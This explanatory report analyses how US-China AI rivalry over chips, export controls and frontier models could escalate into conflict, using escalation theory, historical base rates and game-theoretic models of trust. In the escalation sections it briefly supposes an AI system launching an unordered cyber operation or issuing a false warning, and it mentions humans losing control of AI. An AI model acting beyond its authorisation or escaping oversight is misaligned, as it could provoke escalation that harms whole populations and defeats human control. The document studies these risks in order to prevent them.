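# How AI competition between the United States and China could become conflict: distrust, deal-making, core interests and the means of preventing escalation

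## The warning that AI competition could become conflict

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. They compete over AI models, the chips and electricity that run them, military uses, and whose products and technical standards other countries adopt. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Beijing has restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals in return, and has pushed its companies to make their own chips. The two governments have also struck deals. In October 2025, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a trade truce that suspended tariffs and export restrictions.

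Some analysts in both countries warn that this competition could turn into conflict, meaning a dispute in which at least one state tries to damage the other by sabotage, destructive cyber attack or armed force. Their argument depends on facts about the rivalry, especially about chips.

### What the two countries compete over

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in frontier models, which are those at or near the highest current level of general capability. China has no company at that level but has many more contenders, dozens according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Many release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The German broadcaster DW (2026) links this approach to American limits on chips, saying that firms unable to buy the best hardware concentrated on models that were good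 enough.

The United States has the advantage in funding, and China has it in electricity. Private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index figures in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). That is about 23 times the Chinese total, though the comparison leaves out Chinese state funds. Electricity matters because data centres can grow only as fast as power plants and grids allow. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, uses the same Stanford data to list energy infrastructure, patents, publications and robotics as areas where China leads.

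Both countries' armed forces also want AI. An article on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, describes it as central to both military modernisation programmes; Xi wants a "world-class" Chinese military by the middle of the century. In his contribution to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* (2025), Michael O'Hanlon expects the early uses to be sifting satellite images, steering swarms of drones, and directing defences against a Chinese attack on Taiwan, Okinawa or Guam with hundreds or thousands of missiles at once.

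It is less clear whether the two countries want the same thing from AI. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports a Chinese expert's view that American firms are pursuing a "super" intelligence while most Chinese firms build robots and other products that earn money now. But in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Guancha.cn interview, Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan, argues that the two paths are converging, with Americans putting more into grids and factories and the Chinese putting more into frontier models and basic research.

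### Why chips are the point of control

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors working together, and very few companies can help make them. A designer, most often Nvidia of California, designs the circuits with software from a handful of mostly American suppliers. A factory then builds the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. Its machines deposit a film of material, project a pattern onto it with light and etch along the pattern, repeating the cycle dozens of times. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI processors. Each processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, made mainly by two South Korean firms and one American firm.

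A government with power over one of these suppliers can hold up the whole chain. It can't control software in the same way, because anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost. This difference makes export controls attractive, since they require a licence to sell or supply listed goods or services.

Under the American export controls, a company that wants to sell China a chip above set performance thresholds needs permission from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. The rules can also cover chips made abroad, such as in a Taiwanese factory, if American software or machinery was used to make them, as it nearly always is for advanced chips.

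Export limits based on thresholds encourage companies to design chips that fall just below them. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the US government banned its sale there too.

### From Huawei to the second Trump term

Cai divides American policy into stages. The first Trump administration targeted individual companies, putting the telecoms maker Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Its American AI Initiative, from the same year, dealt with domestic research funding, data and standards and was not aimed at China in particular.

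The Biden administration targeted the capability itself. On October 7, 2022, it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them, as well as supercomputing uses in China. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the aim was to keep "as large a lead as possible". The administration changed the thresholds in 2023, and in 2024 it extended the restrictions to high-speed memory, more manufacturing equipment and many more Chinese companies. Officials called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on few technologies, but Cai objects that the range of restricted technologies kept growing. Just before leaving office in January 2025, the administration issued a framework for licensing AI chips worldwide, which Trump's officials withdrew that May.

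Trump's second term has been less predictable. Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration set out to sell the whole American "stack", from chips to applications and standards, to allies and partners. Controls on China stayed, but licences for some Nvidia chips became part of the bargaining with Beijing. Cai describes the result as wider executive discretion and more open deal-making.

China's effort to make its own chips predates the 2022 export controls; the state plan Made in China 2025 dates from 2015. Ryan Hass, another of the Brookings contributors, acknowledges this but argues that the controls increased the effort's scale and speed. By 2025, Chinese products made up more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped within China, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, though this share does not establish that they match Nvidia's best. Cai cautions that pressure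 can force progress but raises costs first, and that a country that responds with second-rate substitutes may make the gap permanent.

### How close Chinese models are

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test and the month. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, similarly estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

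Then, on July 16, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57 on its index, three points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The title of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflects the mood in Washington and Silicon Valley. But in the joint British and American test of hacking ability described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model performed well below the newest frontier systems. Hacking ability is more relevant to the risk of conflict than most of the skills a general index measures.

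On October 9, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put China's AI gap with the United States at around 3 percent, a record low. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of its index with harder tasks in coding and science. Tests with private questions or answers made up 60 percent of the revised index. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12, and by early December it was 18. Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models in the lead again?"), gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, which ranked twelfth.

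The first jump came with a change of tests, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old ones, so it is weak evidence of anyone's progress that autumn. It does suggest that the older tests had hidden a difference, which is how Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, interprets it. The second jump happened on nearly the same tests, after American companies released stronger models and before Chinese companies had responded with their own. That may be an accident of release dates, or it may last. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a lag of up to nine months and points to export controls and to the American crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

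Hass wrote in 2025 that a gap of 1.7 percent would be "the new normal". That now looks too confident, and so do the claims from July that the American lead was over. Within five months, public evidence supported both near parity and a wide American advantage, and officials in Washington or Beijing could have chosen whichever interpretation they feared most.

### The argument in four premises

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, which is a lot for two governments supposedly drifting towards conflict:

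- Beijing, May 13–15: the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, at which the two agreed to open government talks on AI.
- Washington, September: Xi's return visit, in the month when the governments agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.
- Shenzhen, November 19: a meeting around the Asia-Pacific summit, where they agreed to draw up an action plan for what both call "strategic stability".

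The warning is that meetings of this kind do not remove the danger. The version below combines points from different writers.

1. Mutual trust between the two governments is falling.
2. Transactional engagement, which means dealing with a rival through separate, short-term exchanges of concessions with no lasting rules or wider commitments, does not restore trust and may reduce it.
3. The measures each side takes in the rivalry touch core interests: the matters China's government says it will not bargain over, Taiwan first among them, and whatever Washington treats the same way.
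4. Without working means of managing disputes, a quarrel or an accident can escalate, growing in intensity or scope to a degree that at least one side regards as significant.

Therefore competition over AI could become conflict. The conclusion is about what could happen, and none of these writers puts a probability on it.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the fullest case about trust in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). Xiao writes that for much of the past decade, researchers from both countries attended the same conferences and companies worked in a fairly open market. Then, in Xiao's account, American policy recast AI as a national security issue. Washington came to see China's progress as a challenge from a rival system, and Beijing came to see American rules and alliances as containment. Xiao argues that the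 technology adds to the distrust because outsiders cannot easily check what an AI system does or what its owner intends.

Two leaders can be warm towards each other while suspicion persists almost everywhere below them, so the friendly scenes in Shenzhen do not refute the warning. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug, and in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) Xi speaks of a "stable and positive trajectory". But the United States introduced new chip restrictions just before the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect them to strain the détente.

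A contributor to a collection from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP 2026) expects one-sided or short-term bargains to provoke a backlash and leave relations less stable. Xiao offers a possible reason, which is that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency build trust, while Chinese diplomacy tends to treat trust as the condition for cooperating at all. A swap of chips for minerals satisfies neither expectation. Another article on China-US Focus, also from the Chinese side of the debate, takes the opposing view and recommends a "transactional" dialogue on AI because it would start from what each government wants.

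Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that export controls, together with talk of a winner-takes-all race, raise the risk of war. In his scenario, if Beijing believed that American companies using processors made in Taiwan were close to AI that would give the United States a decisive advantage, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have. This could happen even if the belief were false. For the United States, the nearest thing to a core interest is keeping its lead in AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called "of utmost importance" during the Beijing summit.

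The last step, from competition to conflict, could come through an accident as well as a quarrel. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how an AI system could issue a false warning or carry out a cyber operation nobody ordered, and the other government, short of time and trust, could take it for an attack. *Beyond the AI Race*, also by Xiao, adds that such systems act so fast that they leave less time to find out what happened. Kulacki argues that conflict could come without an accident, and that officials are mistaken to think aggressive economic rivalry will not lead to armed conflict, because the postwar peace depended on institutions that limited such rivalry. This argument is weaker than Xiao's because it appeals to experience but gives no case of a technology contest that became a war. The bitter American dispute with Japan over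 semiconductors in the 1980s did not become one, though the two countries were allies.

Xiao's accident could happen even if trust were stable and every deal succeeded. Distrust makes a wrong guess more likely, and a stake like Taiwan makes it more dangerous, but the means of managing disputes would matter without either. A reader who doubts that trust is falling would therefore need a separate reason to reject the warning about accidents.

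Hardly anyone rejects the whole argument, but critics dispute particular steps, several of them in the Brookings collection. Patricia Kim rejects the conclusion most directly. She argues that both powers have too much at stake to risk an escalation they could not control, as with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, and that terrorists and rogue states are the greater worry. This is a good reason to expect restraint from governments that understand the situation, but less so from one that wrongly believes it is already under attack. David Edelman points to November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Relations were very poor at the time, and fear of what the other side might do with AI helped to produce the agreement, so low trust does not rule agreements out. Melanie Sisson thinks the October 2022 package of controls was the main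 shock and that China has since adjusted, which would make each further control less provocative than the one before.

Hass takes a position between the two camps. Hass argues that if neither country is likely to gain a decisive edge, neither has much reason to take desperate measures. But Hass also expects that governments that see only a race will treat every move by the other side as a threat.

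Triolo sees the pursuit of American superiority as a cause of the danger, but Treasury Secretary Bessent treats that superiority as the basis for managing it. In May he said that Washington could discuss AI safety with Beijing because "we are in the lead". Two months later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came within three points of the lead.

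## What separates competition from conflict

Most of what the United States and China do to each other over AI is clearly competition, and a missile strike on a chip factory would be war. The warning is about actions between these extremes, where the two governments may disagree about what has happened.

### From competition to armed conflict

Competition means trying to outdo a rival through one's own efforts, such as training stronger models, building power plants or winning customers. Any loss this causes the rival is a by-product.

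Economic coercion begins when a government uses trade or finance to hurt a rival, or threatens to, in order to change the rival's behavior. In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia and its allies cut flights and trade with Qatar and presented thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The international lawyer Milanovic, in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, calls this "coercion-as-extortion". He distinguishes it from "coercion-as-control", in which one state takes away another's ability to make its own choices, with or without making demands.

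China's rare-earth restrictions of 2025 fit the extortion model, since Beijing suspended them as part of a bargain. The American chip controls fit neither model well. Their aim is to keep a large lead, so there is no demand for China to meet, and China still makes its own AI policy, though with worse chips. The controls are closer to denial, which means keeping a capability from a rival. Denial is hard to class as either competition or coercion, which helps explain why the two governments describe the same rule so differently. The controls became more like extortion once Washington began to bargain with chip licences.

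A crisis starts when leaders think that one side may soon use force and that they have little time to decide what to do. Because a crisis depends on this expectation rather than on the amount of damage, a collision between two warships can cause one when a very high tariff may not.

Armed conflict starts when one state's forces attack the other's territory, people or forces. Scholars who count wars usually also require a minimum number of deaths, often 1,000 a year, so missile strikes that killed 900 people would not count as a war under that threshold.

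The threshold for AI conflict is lower, because sabotage or a destructive cyber attack is enough to meet it. The dispute must be about AI, triggered by AI or fought with AI. At least one state must also intend the damage, so an accidental blackout does not count unless a government responds with deliberate harm. The drawback of this low threshold is that AI conflict can mean anything from one wrecked server hall to a war, so someone who says it is likely may be predicting something quite limited.

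### Three meanings of "AI conflict"

A conflict can be over AI, fought with AI or set off by an AI system, and one war could be all three. Paul Triolo's scenario of a Chinese move against Taiwan is an example of a conflict over AI. A conflict fought with AI uses the technology as a weapon, whatever the dispute is about. An AI system can set off a conflict by giving a false warning or carrying out an operation that no one ordered.

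Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several ways an AI race could make war more likely. AI capability can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, so the two governments may disagree about which is stronger. Hidden cyber attacks may also have weakened one side without its knowledge. Both could then enter a war expecting to win it. Automated weapons would also leave leaders less time to decide. Rendall and colleagues also fear that humans could lose control of AI altogether, which would be a disaster for both countries but not in itself a conflict between them.

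The second meaning is too broad to help assess the warning. Any future war between the United States and China would involve AI, even one over a disputed reef, so the use of AI in a war would not show that competition over AI leads to conflict. Evidence about drone swarms and targeting software is therefore more useful for predicting how a war would go than whether one would start, except where the weapons themselves create fear or leave leaders less time to decide.

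### How disputes escalate

The best-known image of escalation is the ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs and represents a confrontation between two nuclear powers. According to *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a transcription by war-gaming hobbyists on the Baloogan Campaign wiki, the lower rungs include legal but unfriendly gestures (rung 2), shows of force (5) and covert acts of violence (8). Large conventional war is on rung 12, openly deliberate nuclear attacks begin at 21, and the top rung is "spasm" war, in which nuclear weapons are fired without restraint. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 reached only rung 9, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

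In passages available from the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the escalation ladder a "methodological device" for listing a strategist's options and says that no path along it is inevitable. He also thought that coming down was harder than going up, because one side can start a quarrel but an agreement usually requires both.

The ladder can fit real events quite well. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) traced its lower rungs in the build-up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, from a pretext and hostile gestures to sharper threats and troops massed on the border. But that match was made in hindsight, and the Cuban missile crisis also rose several rungs before both sides stepped back.

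Forrest Morgan and colleagues revised Kahn's ladder metaphor in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the think tank RAND for the US Air Force. They point out that people climb ladders deliberately, whereas governments also escalate without meaning to. They instead compare escalation to crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

They also argue that the thresholds of escalation exist in participants' minds, so one side may see a major step where the other sees none. In 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw the first use of these weapons as a major escalation. In the Second World War, by contrast, American submarines gradually destroyed Japan's merchant shipping without any single step that changed the terms of the war.

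Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict, for instance through a new weapon or a new kind of target. Horizontal escalation spreads it to new places. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch think tank HCSS, also counts a move into a new domain as horizontal. China made such a move in response to the chip controls when it withheld minerals, because it had no advanced chips to withhold. RAND adds political escalation, such as larger demands or looser restraints, and warns that a single act can be all three at once.

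How a government came to cross a threshold matters more for prevention, and here the study distinguishes three mechanisms:

- **Deliberate escalation:** a government knows that it is crossing a line and expects to gain. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy, and instead drew the United States into the war.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a government acts on purpose but does not realise that its rival will see the act as an escalation. In 1950, American-led forces drove deep into North Korea, and China entered the war. Beijing thought that it had given a warning, but Washington had not understood it. Historians long assumed that the approach to China's border had provoked Beijing. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, much further south.
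- **Accidental escalation:** something happens that no leader intended. On August 24, 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they don't prevent inadvertent escalation, because the government responsible doesn't realize it is crossing one of its rival's thresholds. To avoid this, it needs to learn where those thresholds are. Preventing accidents requires better control of one's own forces and machines. These remedies can work against each other. Measures to deter an attack may make accidents more likely, and reassurance may encourage a rival that interprets it as reluctance to fight.

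RAND saw a significant risk of inadvertent escalation in a limited clash between the United States and China, because both countries' military doctrines emphasise surprise, speed and deep strikes. The study excludes arms races because states in them usually have ample time to deliberate. Chip controls resemble an arms race more than a battle in this respect, since officials draft them over months. The study's account of escalation applies better once ships, aircraft or cyber units are in contact.

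*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, raises the related objection that few wars have begun without leaders' authorisation. This is consistent with the Korean case, in which Washington misjudged China's threshold for intervening, but Chinese leaders then chose to send troops. An accident or a misreading may create a crisis, but usually somebody still has to decide on war.

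### Five hard cases

A chip embargo would not be AI conflict, because refusing to sell something is not sabotage, cyber attack or armed force. Its severity would depend on how much it cut off. Licensing rules for the best chips are denial, and the existing controls resemble the lawful but unfriendly acts on rung 2 of Kahn's escalation ladder. A ban on nearly all chips, enforced by America's allies as well, would be severe economic coercion and could bring on a crisis. Kahn puts a worldwide embargo on rung 20, just below deliberate nuclear use, partly because the pressure continues for as long as the embargo does. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the United States cut off its oil in 1941, but a navy burns its fuel, whereas a country without new chips can keep using its old ones. Washington would call an embargo a security measure within its rights, while Beijing would probably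 call it containment, as it does the present rules.

Sanctioning an AI company by putting it on the Entity List is closest to what Kahn called legal harassment, rung 7 of his escalation ladder. It goes beyond competition because it hurts the firm on purpose, and it is economic coercion if Washington wants something in return. American officials can say they are punishing the company's conduct, not attacking China, but that is harder for Beijing to accept if it relies on the company for its national plans. If Washington later removes the firm from the list in exchange for a concession, the original reasons will look like a pretext.

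Stealing a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) is espionage rather than AI conflict, even if the loss is enormous, because the original still works. The victim might still treat the theft as an attack if it thought the model put it years ahead. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to corrupt or delete it, and the victim's security staff can't be sure which the intruder came to do. Each government would tend to see its own theft as ordinary intelligence work and the other's as aggression.

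Covert damage to a data centre, such as a state's agents wrecking the cooling system or destroying the data, is AI conflict even if nobody dies. It is at about rung 8 on Kahn's ladder, which includes violence through clandestine channels. The attacker might consider it a limited, deniable act well short of war, while the victim might see an attack on its homeland, which RAND lists among the most obvious thresholds. But the victim would first have to rule out an ordinary fire or fault, and then identify who caused the damage. An attacker that expected to stay hidden might take a risk it would never take openly.

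A blockade that stops chip shipments is at least a crisis and may already be armed conflict, because warships that turn back cargo are using or threatening force. Some lawyers consider a peaceful blockade a lawful measure short of war, as Engle (2013) does in *A Pacific Blockade of Syria*, but the United Nations General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a blockade of another state's ports or coasts. The dispute would be sharpest over Taiwan, which Beijing considers its own territory. Chinese officials could present the operation as a customs inspection, while Washington saw it as force against a partner. Whether it was AI conflict would depend on the reason for it. If Beijing acted to prevent Taiwanese independence, and AI systems had no part in starting or fighting the dispute, it would be a conflict over sovereignty, even though it would have enormous effects on AI.

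This uncertainty can be useful to a government that wants to act without starting a war. RAND (2016) describes how rivals of the United States exploit and stretch its thresholds with measures short of war. This approach is safe only if the government judges the other side's thresholds correctly.

### How often rivals have fought

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, produced the best-known figure on how often a rising power and a ruling power go to war. He named the pattern Thucydides's Trap, after Thucydides's claim that the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war between them inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The four exceptions were Spain's rise against Portugal, America's against Britain, the Soviet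 Union's against the United States, and Germany's against Britain and France after the Cold War.

Twelve out of 16 is 75 percent, but the sample is small. Even if the cases were independent draws from the same process, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. The cases are not independent, since the Habsburgs appear in three of the first four.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, accuses Allison of unclear definitions, of leaving out other causes of war and of selection bias. The project replies, in the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, that it avoids the usual problem of an unrepresentative sample because it tried to include every case since 1500. That reply depends on agreement about what counts as a case, and a group at New York University that re-examined the project found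 no formal definition of "rising" or "ruling" power. The project took its cases from leading histories, and when historians disagreed it deferred to one reference work. Such histories may well give more space to rivalries that led to war, which would make peaceful ones easier to miss.

Treating a long period as a single case also raises the project's total. The Habsburg and Ottoman empires make up one case, with wars between 1526 and 1699, and two neighbouring empires had many chances to fight in those 173 years. People worried about AI want to know the risk of war in the next ten years, and a finding that rivals went to war at some point is much weaker than a finding that they did so within ten years.

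Other scholars doubt that the shift in power caused the wars. Wan (2026), in *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?*, sorts the same 16 cases by whether alliances were involved. War followed in nine of the ten cases with alliances and in three of the six without. Wan concludes that war is less likely now, other things being equal, because Trump is loosening American alliances and China avoids binding ones. These groups are too small to establish that alliances caused the wars, and a weaker alliance might also tempt an attacker. Wan argues more convincingly that the frequency of war across many rivalries is not the probability of war in one of them, especially when only the two world wars and the Cold War are comparable in scale.

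Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, asks what China and the United States could want badly enough to risk nuclear destruction. Only two of Allison's 16 cases, the Soviet and the recent German ones, belong to the nuclear age, and neither ended in war. Two cases prove little, but they are a better guide than the sixteenth-century ones. Allison does not claim that war is inevitable, and the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap* states that its purpose is to prevent war.

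The Cold War offers a different count. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look at smaller wars in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. There were dozens, and none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. To explain this, they break the risk into factors:

*risk = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation)*

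A very low result could mean that escalation was unlikely, or that leaders were good at stopping it. Kempkey and colleagues argue for the second. The 1973 Middle East war led the United States to raise its nuclear alert level. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. In a separate set of 58 cases, great powers' commitments to defend an ally failed to prevent escalation 41.4 percent of the time. Kempkey and colleagues think the peace depended on communication channels built over decades, decisions that took hours rather than seconds, some distance between the superpowers and the forces they backed, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised.

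They raise the strongest objection themselves, that governments use proxies precisely to avoid fighting each other. A record of zero failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If there were 50 such wars, it would still be compatible with a risk of up to about 6 percent in each.

The count of zero conflicts also depends on how conflict is defined. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea, which would qualify under a threshold as low as the one used for AI conflict. The count also covers only the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years.

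Some of this history applies to AI. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which still give their leaders a strong reason to avoid war, whatever the dispute. Other parts apply poorly, because the power shifts in Allison's cases mostly took decades, whereas the measured gap between American and Chinese models changed greatly within five months of 2026. The restraints of the Cold War also depended on time and communication, and Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to strain both by speeding up decisions and making disinformation convincing. They judge it "somewhat likely" that smaller wars will raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances, but they think the increase may be small and that AI could also improve early warning.

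There is no comparable record of conflict set off by an AI system. Allison's count and the Cold War count also include only open war, so they leave out sabotage and destructive cyber attacks, the forms of AI conflict that either government could most easily turn to.

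## How distrust grows and feeds on itself

The warning rests on the premise that Washington and Beijing trust each other less than they used to. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, defines trust between states as a government's belief that its rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy government, in this sense, holds back when it expects the other side to do the same, while an untrustworthy one would press ahead to gain an advantage.

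Trust of this kind comes in degrees and doesn't require liking or shared values. It is hard to measure because it is a belief that officials hold, and what they show in public is often a performance, such as an angry statement meant for voters at home or a friendly greeting meant for the cameras. Observers have to infer a decline in trust from what governments do, which is difficult because fear and greed often lead governments to take the same actions.

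### Why AI worsens the security dilemma

That resemblance causes the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and both end up worse off. The political theorist John Herz named the dilemma in 1950. Xiao applies it to AI, arguing that neither the United States nor China would be safer if they gave up all cooperation on the technology.

Robert Jervis explained in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. Its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a government can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A line of fortresses can't invade anyone, so a state that builds one becomes safer without alarming its neighbours. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and the same weapons serve for both attack and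 defence. Even states that want only to be left alone then have reason to arm early and assume the worst about each other.

AI fits Jervis's second condition badly, because a model that can find flaws in its owner's software can also find them in a rival's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, reports that the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and that the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The paper adds that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. It also quotes a Chinese security analyst with the reverse worry, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had set up an automatic Gatling gun.

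It is less clear whether AI favours attackers overall. Defenders who get a model first can repair flaws before anyone exploits them, but only if they work quickly.

Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate. Anthropic says that China's armed forces already buy commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could field a new capability within weeks. American policy gives Chinese planners the same reason to treat a new American chatbot as a potential military asset. In June, Trump signed a memorandum ordering the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and protect them from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

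*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the parallel fears this distrust has produced. American officials have used export controls to decide who may use the most capable American models, partly because they suspect that people in China would use them to attack American infrastructure. Chinese officials, who fear the same from the United States, are moving towards keeping their country's best models closed and limited to approved users. Each government can call its policy defensive, but each policy also makes it harder for the other side to examine the models it fears.

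AI capability would be hard to observe even without secrecy. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside, and within a few months in 2026, public tests gave very different impressions of China's position. How a finished model was made is also open to dispute. DeepSeek became famous for a training cost of $5.6 million, but three American security agencies now contend that the figure leaves out the cost of data taken from American models. If they are right, DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence of what China can do alone than investors and officials first thought. Outsiders can't settle the matter by examining the model's answers or its published parameters.

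### How much trust restraint requires

Game theorists can calculate how much trust restraint requires. Suppose each government must choose whether to race or hold back on some dangerous kind of AI without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 4. A government that races against a restrained rival gets 3, because it gains an advantage but still faces the danger. If both race, each gets 2, and a government that holds back alone gets 0. The first number in each pair below is the American payoff.

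| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The competition is an assurance game. Both governments prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, so neither has a motive to cheat if it is sure the other will hold back. But if each expects the other to race, each does better by racing than by holding back alone.

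The choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will hold back. A government can expect 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, if it races. Holding back is better only when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p* has to be above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither side raced.

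Now suppose that being left behind is a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 0. Holding back then brings 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4, which exceeds *p* + 2 only when *p* is above 6/7, about 86 percent. The higher stakes mean that each side needs more trust than before to hold back, even if neither has become more aggressive.

In general, let *R* be the payoff from joint restraint, *T* from racing against a restrained rival, *P* from racing when both race, and *S* from holding back alone. Restraint pays when the probability that the rival holds back is above this threshold:

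*threshold = (P − S) ÷ [(P − S) + (R − T)]*

*P − S* is what a government loses by being the only one to hold back, and *R − T* is what it gains by joining in restraint instead of exploiting it. The formula applies only if both differences are positive. If *T* is larger than *R*, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so more trust would not make restraint the better choice.

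Much of the argument about an AI race is about the values of these four numbers. People who think that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other give *T* a very high value and *S* a very low one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues for the opposite values. Abiri thinks that leads in AI vanish within months and that a race without safeguards exposes both countries to cyber attacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody controls. Short-lived leads would lower *T* and raise *S*, and shared dangers would lower *P*. If *P* fell from 2 to 1 in the original game, the threshold would drop from 2/3 to 1/2. Abiri's evidence that leads are short-lived was that the performance gap had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The wider gap of late 2026 weakens that evidence, but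 the argument about shared dangers doesn't depend on the gap.

Restraint becomes even harder when each government also doubts that the other trusts it, so two governments that think fairly well of each other can still race. Washington might think that Beijing is 80 percent likely to be trustworthy, but also that a trustworthy Beijing would hold back only 80 percent of the time, because it isn't sure of Washington. If an untrustworthy Beijing would always race, the chance that Beijing holds back is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which is just under the threshold.

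The same arithmetic explains how distrust feeds on itself. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Washington is trustworthy, and Washington then announces a new restriction. Beijing believes an untrustworthy Washington would do this 90 percent of the time, and a trustworthy but worried one 60 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in light of evidence, Beijing's trust should fall to 61 percent. If Beijing underestimates how worried the Americans are and uses 30 percent instead of 60, its trust falls to 44 percent. Beijing then takes precautions, and Washington reasons the same way about Beijing.

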